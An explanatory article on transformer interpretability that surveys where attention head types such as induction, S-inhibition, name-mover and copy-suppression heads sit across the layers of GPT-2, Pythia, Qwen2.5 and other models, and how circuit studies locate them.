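# Where attention head types sit in a transformer's depth, and whether inference passes through universal stages

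## Layers, attention heads and three ways to compare depth

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It computes the prediction in a fixed number of steps called layers. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 12 layers, and the largest GPT-2 has 48. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each position separately. The attention sublayer is made up of units called attention heads, which run in parallel. Researchers have named types of heads after their functions. Some heads attend to the previous token, some continue a repeated pattern, and some lower the probability of a word that has already appeared.

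These names don't indicate where in the stack each type sits. A type's position might stay the same or change as models get deeper. If most types keep their positions, every model might process its input through the same sequence of stages.

### The residual stream

Between one layer and the next, the model holds a single vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the update for layer l in two steps. The attention sublayer computes an output a(l) from a normalised copy of the stream h(l) and adds it. The MLP then computes m(l) from a normalised copy of that sum and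 adds its own output. Together:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Layers are numbered from 0, starting at the input. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

A head does two separable things with the residual stream. It determines where to attend by computing a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position so far; the better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. It determines what to move by computing a value vector at each position, averaging the values weighted by attention, and adding the result, after one more linear map, to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues report that a head typically has 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of the largest models has tens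 of thousands, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream without interfering with each other. A head's output stays in the stream until a later layer removes it.

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The stream entering layer 9 contains the embedding and the outputs of layers 0 to 8, so a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote. The head in layer 2 cannot read layer 9's output, because layer 2 finishes before layer 9 runs. Heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output either. The same limit applies when a head attends to earlier words, because a head in layer 2 reads each earlier word's stream as it stood on entering layer 2. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore treats the model as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way connections without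 loops, in which any component can influence any later one. When the model generates text, only the chosen token passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

### The induction circuit and the order it forces

The best-understood case of one head depending on another is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which the circuit raises the probability of "sat". If each word is one token, it works like this:

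1. At the first "sat", a previous-token head attends one position back and copies information about "cat" into the stream. The position of "sat" now carries a record that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", an induction head forms a query that matches positions whose record reads "cat". The key at "sat" fits, so the head attends there and copies "sat" into the prediction.

The second step cannot do without the first. A head computes its attention score from the streams at two positions, the one it looks from and the one it looks at. Unless an earlier head has written the preceding word into the stream at "sat", nothing at that position connects it with "cat". The previous-token head must therefore sit in an earlier layer than the induction head. (Models that store position in the stream have a second way to build the circuit, but it too needs two heads in sequence.)

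Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture. Ordinary one-layer models in their experiments never formed induction heads. When the researchers let each key blend in the key of the previous token, which builds the first step into the architecture, one-layer models gained the improvement in prediction over a long text that they had lacked. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) provides further evidence from a trained two-layer model. The researchers cut the path from the first-layer heads to the output while leaving the second layer's attention patterns and values intact. Accuracy went from 99.99% to 99.98%, so nearly everything the first layer contributed to the task passed through the second.

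Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that one layer cannot solve this task efficiently. Given a sequence of n tokens, the model must output at each position the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. A one-layer transformer with h heads, width m and p bits of numerical precision can do this only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n.

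Their argument uses the model to send a message. Alice holds k bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice does not know which, so she has to send at least k bits. The model's input lists Alice's bits in a row, with a marker from Bob before each: a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before every other. The input ends with another question mark, where the correct output is the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer model, each head's output at that last token is a weighted average over all the tokens, and Alice can calculate her tokens' share of it without knowing Bob's choice. She sends that share in roughly m × p bits per head, and Bob completes the calculation. A small one-layer model that solved the task would therefore let Alice send fewer than k bits, which is impossible. The argument fails for two layers because, by the second layer, each of Alice's positions may already have taken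 in the marker before it through a previous-token head. A two-layer model needs only a constant number of heads, constant width, and precision that grows with the logarithm of n.

The proof sets a minimum of two layers but does not specify which two. In a 48-layer model, they could be layers 0 and 1 or layers 30 and 40. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens, so matching more tokens does not raise the minimum.

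### Same order, same fraction, same layer

To compare models of different size, it helps to express a layer's place as a relative depth: its index divided by the index of the last layer, so that the first layer is at 0 and the last at 1. Layer 5 of a 12-layer model is at 5/11, or 0.45. The statement that a head type "sits in the same place" in a deeper model can then mean three different things, and they predict very different layers. Suppose a type sits at layer 5 of 12, and take a 48-layer model:

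| What stays the same | Predicted layer of 48 | Relative depth there |
|---|---|---|
| Order among head types | Any, if the order holds | Any |
| Fraction of total depth | About 21 | 0.45 |
| Absolute layer | 5 | 0.11 |

The claim about order is the weakest of the three, and each of the other two implies it. Induction heads use the output of previous-token heads, so finding previous-token heads below induction heads in every model only confirms what the circuit requires. It does not show that either type stays at the same fraction of depth or the same layer number across models. If neither of two head types feeds the other, even their order has to be measured.

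Separating the other two claims requires models of very different depths. If fractional depth stays fixed, a head at layer 5 of a 24-layer model should appear at about layer 7 of a 32-layer model. That shift is easy to miss because heads of the same type can be widely scattered. Olsson and colleagues, for example, describe induction heads at both layer 7 and layer 21 of one 40-layer model. Fractional depth is also coarse in shallow models. Neighbouring layers of a 12-layer model are 0.09 apart, which equals about four layers in a 48-layer model.

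Studies also calculate relative depth differently. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, number layers from 1 and divide by the total, which would put the same layer 5 of 12, counted from 0, at 0.50. In shallow models, a difference of a few hundredths between two studies may come only from these conventions.

### Ablation, deletion, swaps and the logit lens

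An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the model's prediction depends on that head. Testing this requires an intervention, usually an ablation, in which the researcher replaces the head's output with something uninformative and measures how the prediction changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference texts, so it deletes only the information that varies from text to text, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a fixed mean and a part that depends on the input. Mean ablation removes only the input-dependent part, while zero ablation removes both.

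The choice between zeros and means can determine the result. Later layers may rely on the constant part of a component's output, in which case replacing the output with zeros does damage even if the component carried no information about the particular text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the researchers kept a small circuit and ablated most of the other connections between components. Accuracy fell to 0.5% or less with zeros in models of 410 million parameters or more, but stayed between 14% and 68% with means in the models tested. Li and Subramani, however, ran their own experiments with both methods and reached the same conclusions.

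Layer deletion is zero ablation of a whole layer. The model runs with h(l+1) = h(l), so later layers receive the residual stream without that layer's contribution. An adjacent swap keeps every layer but reverses the order of two neighbours. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, run layer l+1 before layer l, so 1-2-3-4-5 becomes 1-2-4-3-5. The swap should hurt performance if layer 4 depends on something layer 3 writes, and should matter little if the two layers do unrelated or interchangeable work.

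Researchers often score such interventions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two are identical. If the intact model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the altered model gives each 0.5, the divergence from the first to the second is 0.53 bits. In the opposite direction it is 0.74 bits, so the order matters when comparing figures. KL divergence also reflects changes that leave the top prediction intact, which accuracy misses.

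The logit lens takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer, normalises it and applies the unembedding directly, without changing the model's run. This gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Applying it after each layer shows how the prediction forms.

The logit lens works well on GPT-2 and badly on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions were off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, applies a small trained correction to each layer's output before the unembedding. A poor logit lens reading is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the information, because the layer may store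 it in a different form.

### Specialised parts or gradual refinement

Two views of what depth is for underlie the question of where components sit. In the first, a model consists of components with distinct functions, and later components build on the results of earlier ones. The induction circuit is the standard example. If the whole model works this way, each function has a proper place in the sequence, and moving or removing a layer should break whatever depends on it.

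In the other picture, iterative inference, many similar layers each improve the prediction a little. The idea comes from work on earlier residual networks, which share the transformer's additive update. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) proposed that successive blocks refine one estimate without moving to a new level of abstraction. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) reported that running the last block of a trained 110-layer image classifier 20 extra times, with its output scaled down, improved the loss on the training data. In the language model Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues found that every layer's update pointed towards lower loss at least 95% of the time, though the alignment was slight. That result is consistent with iterative inference but doesn't rule out specialised parts, since a head with a single narrow job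 would also lower the loss.

Liu and colleagues consider what such pictures imply for models of different depth. If layers build successive levels of abstraction, a shallow and a deep model should have similar representations at the same layer number, and the deep model should add new levels on top, which is the absolute-layer claim. If layers instead follow one smooth path in small steps, a deeper model takes smaller steps, and a given point on the path should fall at about the same fraction of depth. A third possibility is that layers act as an ensemble, each making a similar but noisy correction, so that their errors partly cancel. A layer's position within such a group would be only loosely fixed.

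One model can combine these. In Pythia-410m, Liu and colleagues found that the first and last layers turn the residual stream by nearly a right angle, while most middle layers turn it by small, similar amounts. They concluded that no single regime fully explains the model. Lad and colleagues also try to combine specialised parts with gradual refinement, hypothesising that inference has four successive stages.

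## GPT-2 small: one circuit with head types from early layers to late

One way to find where head types sit is to trace every head that contributes to a single task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) does this for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its main example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is its subject. A simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

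Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The researchers traced most of this difference to a circuit, a subset of the model's components that carries out one task. The circuit contains 26 attention heads of seven types, spread from layer 0 to layer 11.

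### How path patching found the heads

Ablating a head reveals its total effect, including whatever later heads do with its output, but not which later heads those are. Path patching can identify them by measuring how much one head, the sender, affects one chosen destination, the receiver. It needs a second sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.

1. The researchers run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
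2. They run the original sentence again with all heads frozen at their stored outputs, except the sender, which takes its output from the three-name sentence. They record what the receiver would compute from the altered stream.
3. They run the original sentence a last time, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it respond.

If the gap between the two names' logits shrinks, the receiver was using helpful information from the sender. Freezing the other heads blocks every route through a third head. The MLPs still recompute, so a route through an MLP counts as direct.

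Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They first took the final residual stream at "to" as the receiver and found that only a few heads near the top of the model had much effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the gap, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three are the name movers, which attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction. They also copy other names. Given a name's vector as input, they placed that name among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

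The next receiver was the name movers' queries, which determine where they attend. Four heads stood out: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. From "to", they attend to the second "John" and write a signal that turns the name movers away from him. The researchers named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. Their signal has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. By inverting or scrambling each part separately, the researchers found that the logit gap is roughly

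2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted. T is 1 for the correct identity, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the wrong one of the two names. With both signals correct, the formula gives 3.30 and the measured value is 3.55. With both inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value is −3.16, so the model ranks "John" above the other name.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but their output encodes the position of the first, so some earlier head must have brought that information forward. Patching their values identified two pairs of earlier heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to the word after the first. Here their output indicates the position of the first "John" rather than predicting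 the next word. Patching the induction heads' keys then led to two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. A search through the S-inhibition heads' keys added three heads with less distinct attention patterns: 0.10, which resembles a duplicate-token head, and 5.8 and 5.9, which resemble induction heads.

### The layers of each type

| Head type | Heads | Layers of 12 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
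| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0, 3 | 0.00, 0.27 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2, 4 | 0.18, 0.36 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5, 6 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7, 8 | 0.64, 0.73 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9, 10 | 0.82, 0.91 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 10, 11 | 0.91, 1.00 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | 9, 10, 11 | 0.82 to 1.00 |

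Several of these labels also hold outside the task. On a random sequence followed by an exact repeat, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more strongly than any other heads in the model. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attention to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern.

The map is incomplete, though. The model kept 87% of its logit gap when all heads outside the circuit were mean-ablated, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the logit gaps of the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart. The map also averages over two word orders, with the subject first in half the templates and the indirect object first in the other half. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-2's circuits for these two orders use different algorithms.

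### Which parts of the order the data flow forces

A previous-token head, an induction head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover must run in that order, because each reads what the one before it wrote. This chain takes up at least four of the twelve layers. Attention alone would allow it to run in layers 0 to 3 or in layers 8 to 11. MLPs may limit the placement further, because when Wang and colleagues removed every MLP after the first, the model scored the wrong name 1.1 higher than the right one.

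Duplicate-token heads could sit in a much wider range of layers. They need only the tokens and their positions, which GPT-2's residual stream contains from the start, and they have to precede the S-inhibition heads that use their output, so one could work in layer 6. In GPT-2 small they sit in layers 0 and 3, while the previous-token heads sit in layers 2 and 4, so neither type consistently comes first.

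The data flow therefore explains why name movers come after S-inhibition heads, but not why they sit at 0.82 to 0.91 of the model's depth. Whether the negative name movers must come after the name movers depends on what determines which token they suppress.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

On this task the negative name movers lower the correct answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained why such heads exist by studying 10.7 on ordinary web text. In "All's fair in love and", the model is inclined to repeat "love", and lowering that guess leaves more probability for "war". It works in three steps:

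1. Components in earlier layers copy "love" into the stream at "and" as a guess at the next word.
2. Head 10.7 forms its query from that stream. The query matches the keys of context tokens that the model is currently predicting, so the head attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

The head's weights support steps 2 and 3. The researchers used each token's unembedding vector as a query against the keys of the whole vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. They then calculated how the head's output changes the logits when it attends to each token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most.

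To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head's output. They kept only the contributions from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and only the part of each contribution that lowers the attended token's own logit. The average KL divergence from the intact model was 23.1% of the divergence caused by mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output, so copy suppression explains 76.9% of that effect. Applying only the token restriction preserved 95.2% of the effect, and applying only the logit restriction preserved 81.1%.

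The head has to come after the components whose guess it corrects, because the query in step 2 has nothing to match until a guess is in the stream. In the Mary and John sentence, the name movers supply the guess. Head 10.7 can read the output of 9.6 and 9.9 but not that of 10.0, which is in the same layer. Head 11.10 can read all three, as well as 10.7. Because the name movers have raised "Mary", both heads lower it, but not by enough to change the top prediction.

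This requirement applies to copy suppression, but other heads can suppress a token through a different mechanism. In a small transformer trained to sort lists, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a suppressing head that works in parallel with the copying head. It attends to the same tokens through its own weights and does not receive the copying head's output, so it need not come later. Copy suppression itself does not have to happen at the end of the stack, since a guess formed in layer 3 could be suppressed in layer 4. One head can also fit two labels. McDougall and colleagues list 8.10, an S-inhibition head in the circuit above, as a negative head because it spreads the model's probability more widely over tokens.

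The suppressors keep their role across tasks. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 act as negative heads on prompts that ask for a fact about a country, where they mainly lower the probability of repeating the country's name.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit gap fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss, an effect known as self-repair. The researchers labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, but the others differ. Head 11.2, for instance, attends more to the subject than to the indirect object.

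Copy suppression accounts for part of the recovery. Without the name movers, nothing promotes "Mary" as strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to these negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10. The backup heads normally attend less to a name that the name movers have copied, but without the name movers they attend to it more and copy it themselves.

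This explanation cannot apply to all eight backup heads. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and run before the third, 10.0, so removing the name movers cannot change their output. If their effect on the prediction grows, the cause must be later in the model. The final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the unembedding, may be one cause. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that changes in this scaling contribute to self-repair, as do small sets of neurons.

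Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. Rushing and Nanda observed self-repair across several model families and sizes, but the recovery was usually partial and varied widely between prompts.

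Self-repair makes it harder to locate head types by ablation. Removing a name mover may do little damage because later heads compensate for it. The head whose removal damages performance most is therefore not necessarily the one that copies the name, and may instead be one that many other heads depend on.

### The same types in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and found the same types of head. The layer numbers of these heads let us test whether a head type keeps its layer number or its relative depth in a larger model. In the table below, the second column shows where each type would sit in GPT-2 medium if it kept its layer number from GPT-2 small, and the third shows where it would sit if it kept its relative depth. The fourth column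 gives the layers of the heads the paper names, and the last converts them to relative depth.

| Head type | Same layer | Same fraction | Found in GPT-2 medium | Relative depth found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 0.26 |
| Induction | 5 to 6 | 10 to 13 | 6 to 9 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| S-inhibition | 7 to 8 | 15 to 17 | 12 to 13 | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Name mover | 9 to 10 | 19 to 21 | 14 to 19 | 0.61 to 0.83 |
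| Negative name mover | 10 to 11 | 21 to 23 | 19 | 0.83 |

The head types appear in the same order in the larger model, but neither their layer numbers nor their fractional depths in GPT-2 small predict their positions well. From induction heads onwards, most heads sit at a higher layer number than in GPT-2 small, but at a smaller fraction of the model's depth. The name movers are still in the second half of the model, but they spread over six layers. Four more layers follow the negative name mover, whereas one of GPT-2 small's two negative name movers is in the last layer. These are only two models from one family. The researchers also named the most important heads rather than every head of a type, so the exact ranges depend on the cutoff they chose.

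The negative name mover, 19.1, also differs in that it attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit, which helps with the task. It contributes more to the logit gap than any other head. Its queries depend mainly on heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, most of which play no part in steering the name movers. It must come after those heads, but the evidence doesn't show that it depends on the name movers' prediction the way 10.7 does. McDougall and colleagues did find copy suppression in GPT-2 medium. When they applied the query-matching test to all its heads, the two that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on the indirect-object task.

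In GPT-2 medium, the positions of the head types hold across tasks. Merullo and colleagues also had the model name the colour of one object in a list, and 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same as in the earlier task. The inhibition heads were active but sent no useful signal. Heads in layers 11 to 13 sent the movers information about which object the question referred to. When the researchers forced the inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend to the wrong colours, the movers attended less to those colours and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads could evidently use the inhibition signal even though the model had not produced it on this task.

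### Pythia and Qwen2.5

The Pythia models come in several sizes, with 154 released checkpoints of each, so they can be compared across both size and training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied the indirect-object circuit in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers, copy-suppression heads and S-inhibition heads took part at every size. In the early part of the circuit, every model except the 160M one used duplicate-token heads. This fits the data flow, since induction heads can supply the same pointer.

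Individual heads were less stable than the circuit. In Pythia 160M, which has 12 layers, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Its relative depth is 0.36, far earlier than any name mover in GPT-2 small. The same model also has successor heads, which make the next item in a series more likely, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Their function moved much further, from the middle of the model to its last layer, as the main successor head, 5.9, lost the behaviour late in training and 11.0 gained it. Tigges and colleagues nevertheless found that the steps of the indirect-object circuit stayed the same throughout. A function can evidently change layers without disrupting the algorithm, as long as its inputs are still computed in earlier layers.

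As in GPT-2 medium, copy suppression helps Pythia with this task. Both names are already likely when the suppressing heads act, and the heads mainly make the repeated name less likely. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) identified the head that lowers the repeated name most in three fully trained Pythia models: 8.9 in the 160M model, 12.12 in the 410M model and 11.0 in the 1B model. These models have 12, 24 and 16 layers, which puts the heads at relative depths of 0.73, 0.52 and 0.73, all in the second half but well before the end. One head per model is too few to show how position changes with model depth.

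Suppression also develops after copying during training. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160M model chose the correct name only 31.7% of the time. Copying heads were already promoting the repeated name, but head 8.9 gave less than 1% of its attention to that name's second mention. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the suppressing head's final parameters into the early checkpoint of each model. This alone produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. The later development of suppression is consistent with McDougall and colleagues' suggestion that negative heads form to restrain naive copying by earlier parts of the model.

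In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) covered deeper models and a second model family, but asked a different question. Venkatesh ablated each head in turn to find the one whose removal reduced the logit gap most. The table shows these results beside the suppressing heads.

| Model | Layers | Strongest suppressing head (Dahiya and Blondin) | Layer of most damaging ablation (Venkatesh) |
|---|---|---|---|
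| Pythia 160M | 12 | 8.9 (0.73) | 8 (0.73) |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 12.12 (0.52) | – |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 11.0 (0.73) | – |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | – | 12 (0.52) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | – | 16 (0.52) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | – | 23 (1.00) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | – | 0 (0.00) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | – | 0 (0.00) |

As Pythia models get deeper, the most important head moves from layer 8 to 12 to 16, but its relative depth falls from 0.73 to 0.52 and then stays there. The ablations do not show what these heads do. Some may be suppressors, since suppression helps Pythia, and both studies point to layer 8 of the 160M model. The choice of sentences may also matter. Venkatesh measured a logit gap of 0.29 for Pythia 160M before any ablation, while Dahiya and Blondin measured 3.79 on their own sentences.

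In two of the three Qwen2.5 models, the critical head is in the first layer, which appears to contradict the idea that the decisive heads come late. That head is very unlikely to be a name mover like those in GPT-2 small, because no S-inhibition head has run by layer 0 and so nothing could steer a mover away from the repeated name. Ablating all the attention heads in layer 0 also cut these models' accuracy at recalling facts, to 1.7% in the 1.5B model and 4.8% in the 7B model. Layer 0 probably supplies something that most later processing needs, much as the first MLP does in GPT-2 small, where removing it reversed the model's preference between the names.

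Qwen2.5's design makes such a bottleneck more damaging. The 12 heads in each layer of the 1.5B model share only two sets of keys and values, so disabling one set affects every head that uses it. Venkatesh attributes the concentrated damage to this sharing, but acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe. Finding the name movers in Qwen2.5 would require tracing which heads copy the name into the output, as path patching did in GPT-2.

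## Where induction heads sit as models get deeper

Two GPT-2 models are too few to show how the position of induction heads changes with model depth. Olsson and colleagues were the first to survey their position across a wide range of depths, using 34 models with 1 to 40 layers. The small models have 1 to 6 layers, some with MLPs and some attention-only. The full-scale models have 4, 6, 10, 16, 24 and 40 layers and range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

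### The prefix-matching score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to, which they call copying. In ordinary text, a head could find the right word just by attending to words that plausibly come next, and using random tokens rules this out.

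To score prefix matching, the researchers draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones. They repeat the sequence four times and put a start token in front. From the second repeat onwards, every token has earlier copies 25, 50 or 75 positions back, and an induction head should attend to the position just after one of them. (Some of the paper's wording places the target just before the earlier copy, but its examples place it just after.) If A(t, s) is the share of attention that position t pays to position s, the score is

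average over t of Σₖ A(t, t − 25k + 1)

where t runs over the second, third and fourth repeats and k counts back through the earlier copies. A head that attends only to these targets scores 1. One that spreads its attention evenly over all positions so far scores about 0.03. The researchers average the result over ten sequences.

Two other scores accompany it. The copying score measures how much of a head's total boost to the logits goes to the attended token, on a scale from −1 to 1. The previous-token score is a head's average attention to the position just before the current one, measured on text like the training data.

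### From the last layer to the first half

In the attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer. A two-layer model has no other place for them. In a six-layer model they could work as early as layer 1, but they form in layer 5. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, induction heads form more in the second-to-last layer, which is layer 3 of 5 (0.75) or layer 4 of 6 (0.80). In the 24- and 40-layer models, most of them form before the halfway point.

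These results contradict the claim that induction heads stay at a constant fraction of a model's depth. If that fraction were 0.80, they would sit around layer 18 in the 24-layer model and layer 31 in the 40-layer model, but most sit below layer 12 in the first and below layer 20 in the second.

Induction heads do not stay at a constant layer number either. In the attention-only series, each extra layer moves them up by one. In the 40-layer model, they are too scattered for one layer number to describe. Besides the examples at layers 7 and 21, Olsson and colleagues describe a third induction head, which is listed at layer 8 in a table in the paper but at layer 26 in the text.

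Depth may not be the only cause of the drift. The full-scale models get wider as they get deeper, and they were trained on an improved version of the small models' data. Some of their heads can attend only within a fixed distance. The halfway point is also too coarse to show whether the fraction keeps falling between 24 and 40 layers.

One possible reason for the drift is that a deep model has more layers that can use a copied token. Olsson and colleagues suggest something similar for the head that helps with translation at layer 7 of the 40-layer model. This head attends to the matching word in the other language but does not always raise that word's logit directly, and they guess that later layers process its output further.

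### Open models with 12 to 48 layers

Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* covers about 40 open models, some of which Nanda trained for interpretability research. Nanda scored every head in each model on the same measure, prefix matching on repeated random tokens, and plotted the scores in one heatmap per model, with layers along the horizontal axis and heads along the vertical. The heatmaps show the full range of scores because no cutoff separates induction heads from the rest. They show layers by number, not by relative depth.

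Other researchers name individual heads, so we can calculate their relative depths. The largest set comes from Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026). Xu tested models on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair A B and ending with a second A. Xu defined a head's selectivity as its attention to B divided by a baseline for other positions, and counted heads with a selectivity of at least 50 as part of the induction circuit. Xu then ablated these heads together to check that the model needed them to predict B.

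Tom Lieberum applied Olsson and colleagues' definition of induction heads to deeper models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, in a comment included in their paper. Lieberum found that induction heads mostly start around the middle of these models and gave one example from each of two large ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) names four induction heads in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The table combines Lieberum's two examples and the Gemma heads with the GPT-2 heads from the indirect-object circuits.

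| Model | Layers | Layers of named induction heads | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 5, 6 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| GPT-2-style model, 124M | 12 | 7, 8 | 0.64, 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 5, 8 | 0.45, 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 4, 7 | 0.27, 0.47 |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | 2, 4, 12 | 0.13, 0.27, 0.80 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | 5, 7, 9, 12 | 0.33, 0.47, 0.60, 0.80 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 6 to 9 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
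| Pythia 410M | 24 | 7, 8, 11 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 4, 15, 17, 22 | 0.16, 0.60, 0.68, 0.88 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | 12 | 0.39 |
| Olsson and colleagues' largest | 40 | 7, 21 | 0.18, 0.54 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 21 | 0.45 |

The position of induction heads varies widely even among models with the same number of layers. The three 16-layer models have their earliest induction heads at layers 2, 4 and 5 and their latest at 7, 12 and 12. The 124M model has the same design as GPT-2 small but was trained on different web text, and its induction heads sit about two layers higher. Part of that gap may come from the methods, because the GPT-2 small heads come from one task's circuit, while Xu screened every head.

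The Pythia models give a cleaner comparison because they share their training data and Xu tested them all in the same way. If the heads in Pythia 410M were at the same fractions of the model's depth as those in Pythia 160M, they would be near layers 10 and 17. Xu names three of the eleven heads in the circuit, at layers 7, 8 and 11. As in GPT-2, the layer number rises a little while the fraction falls. Pythia 1B helps to separate depth from size because it has more parameters than Pythia 410M but fewer layers. Its fractions are close to those of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, so the fraction does not fall steadily between 12 and 24 layers.

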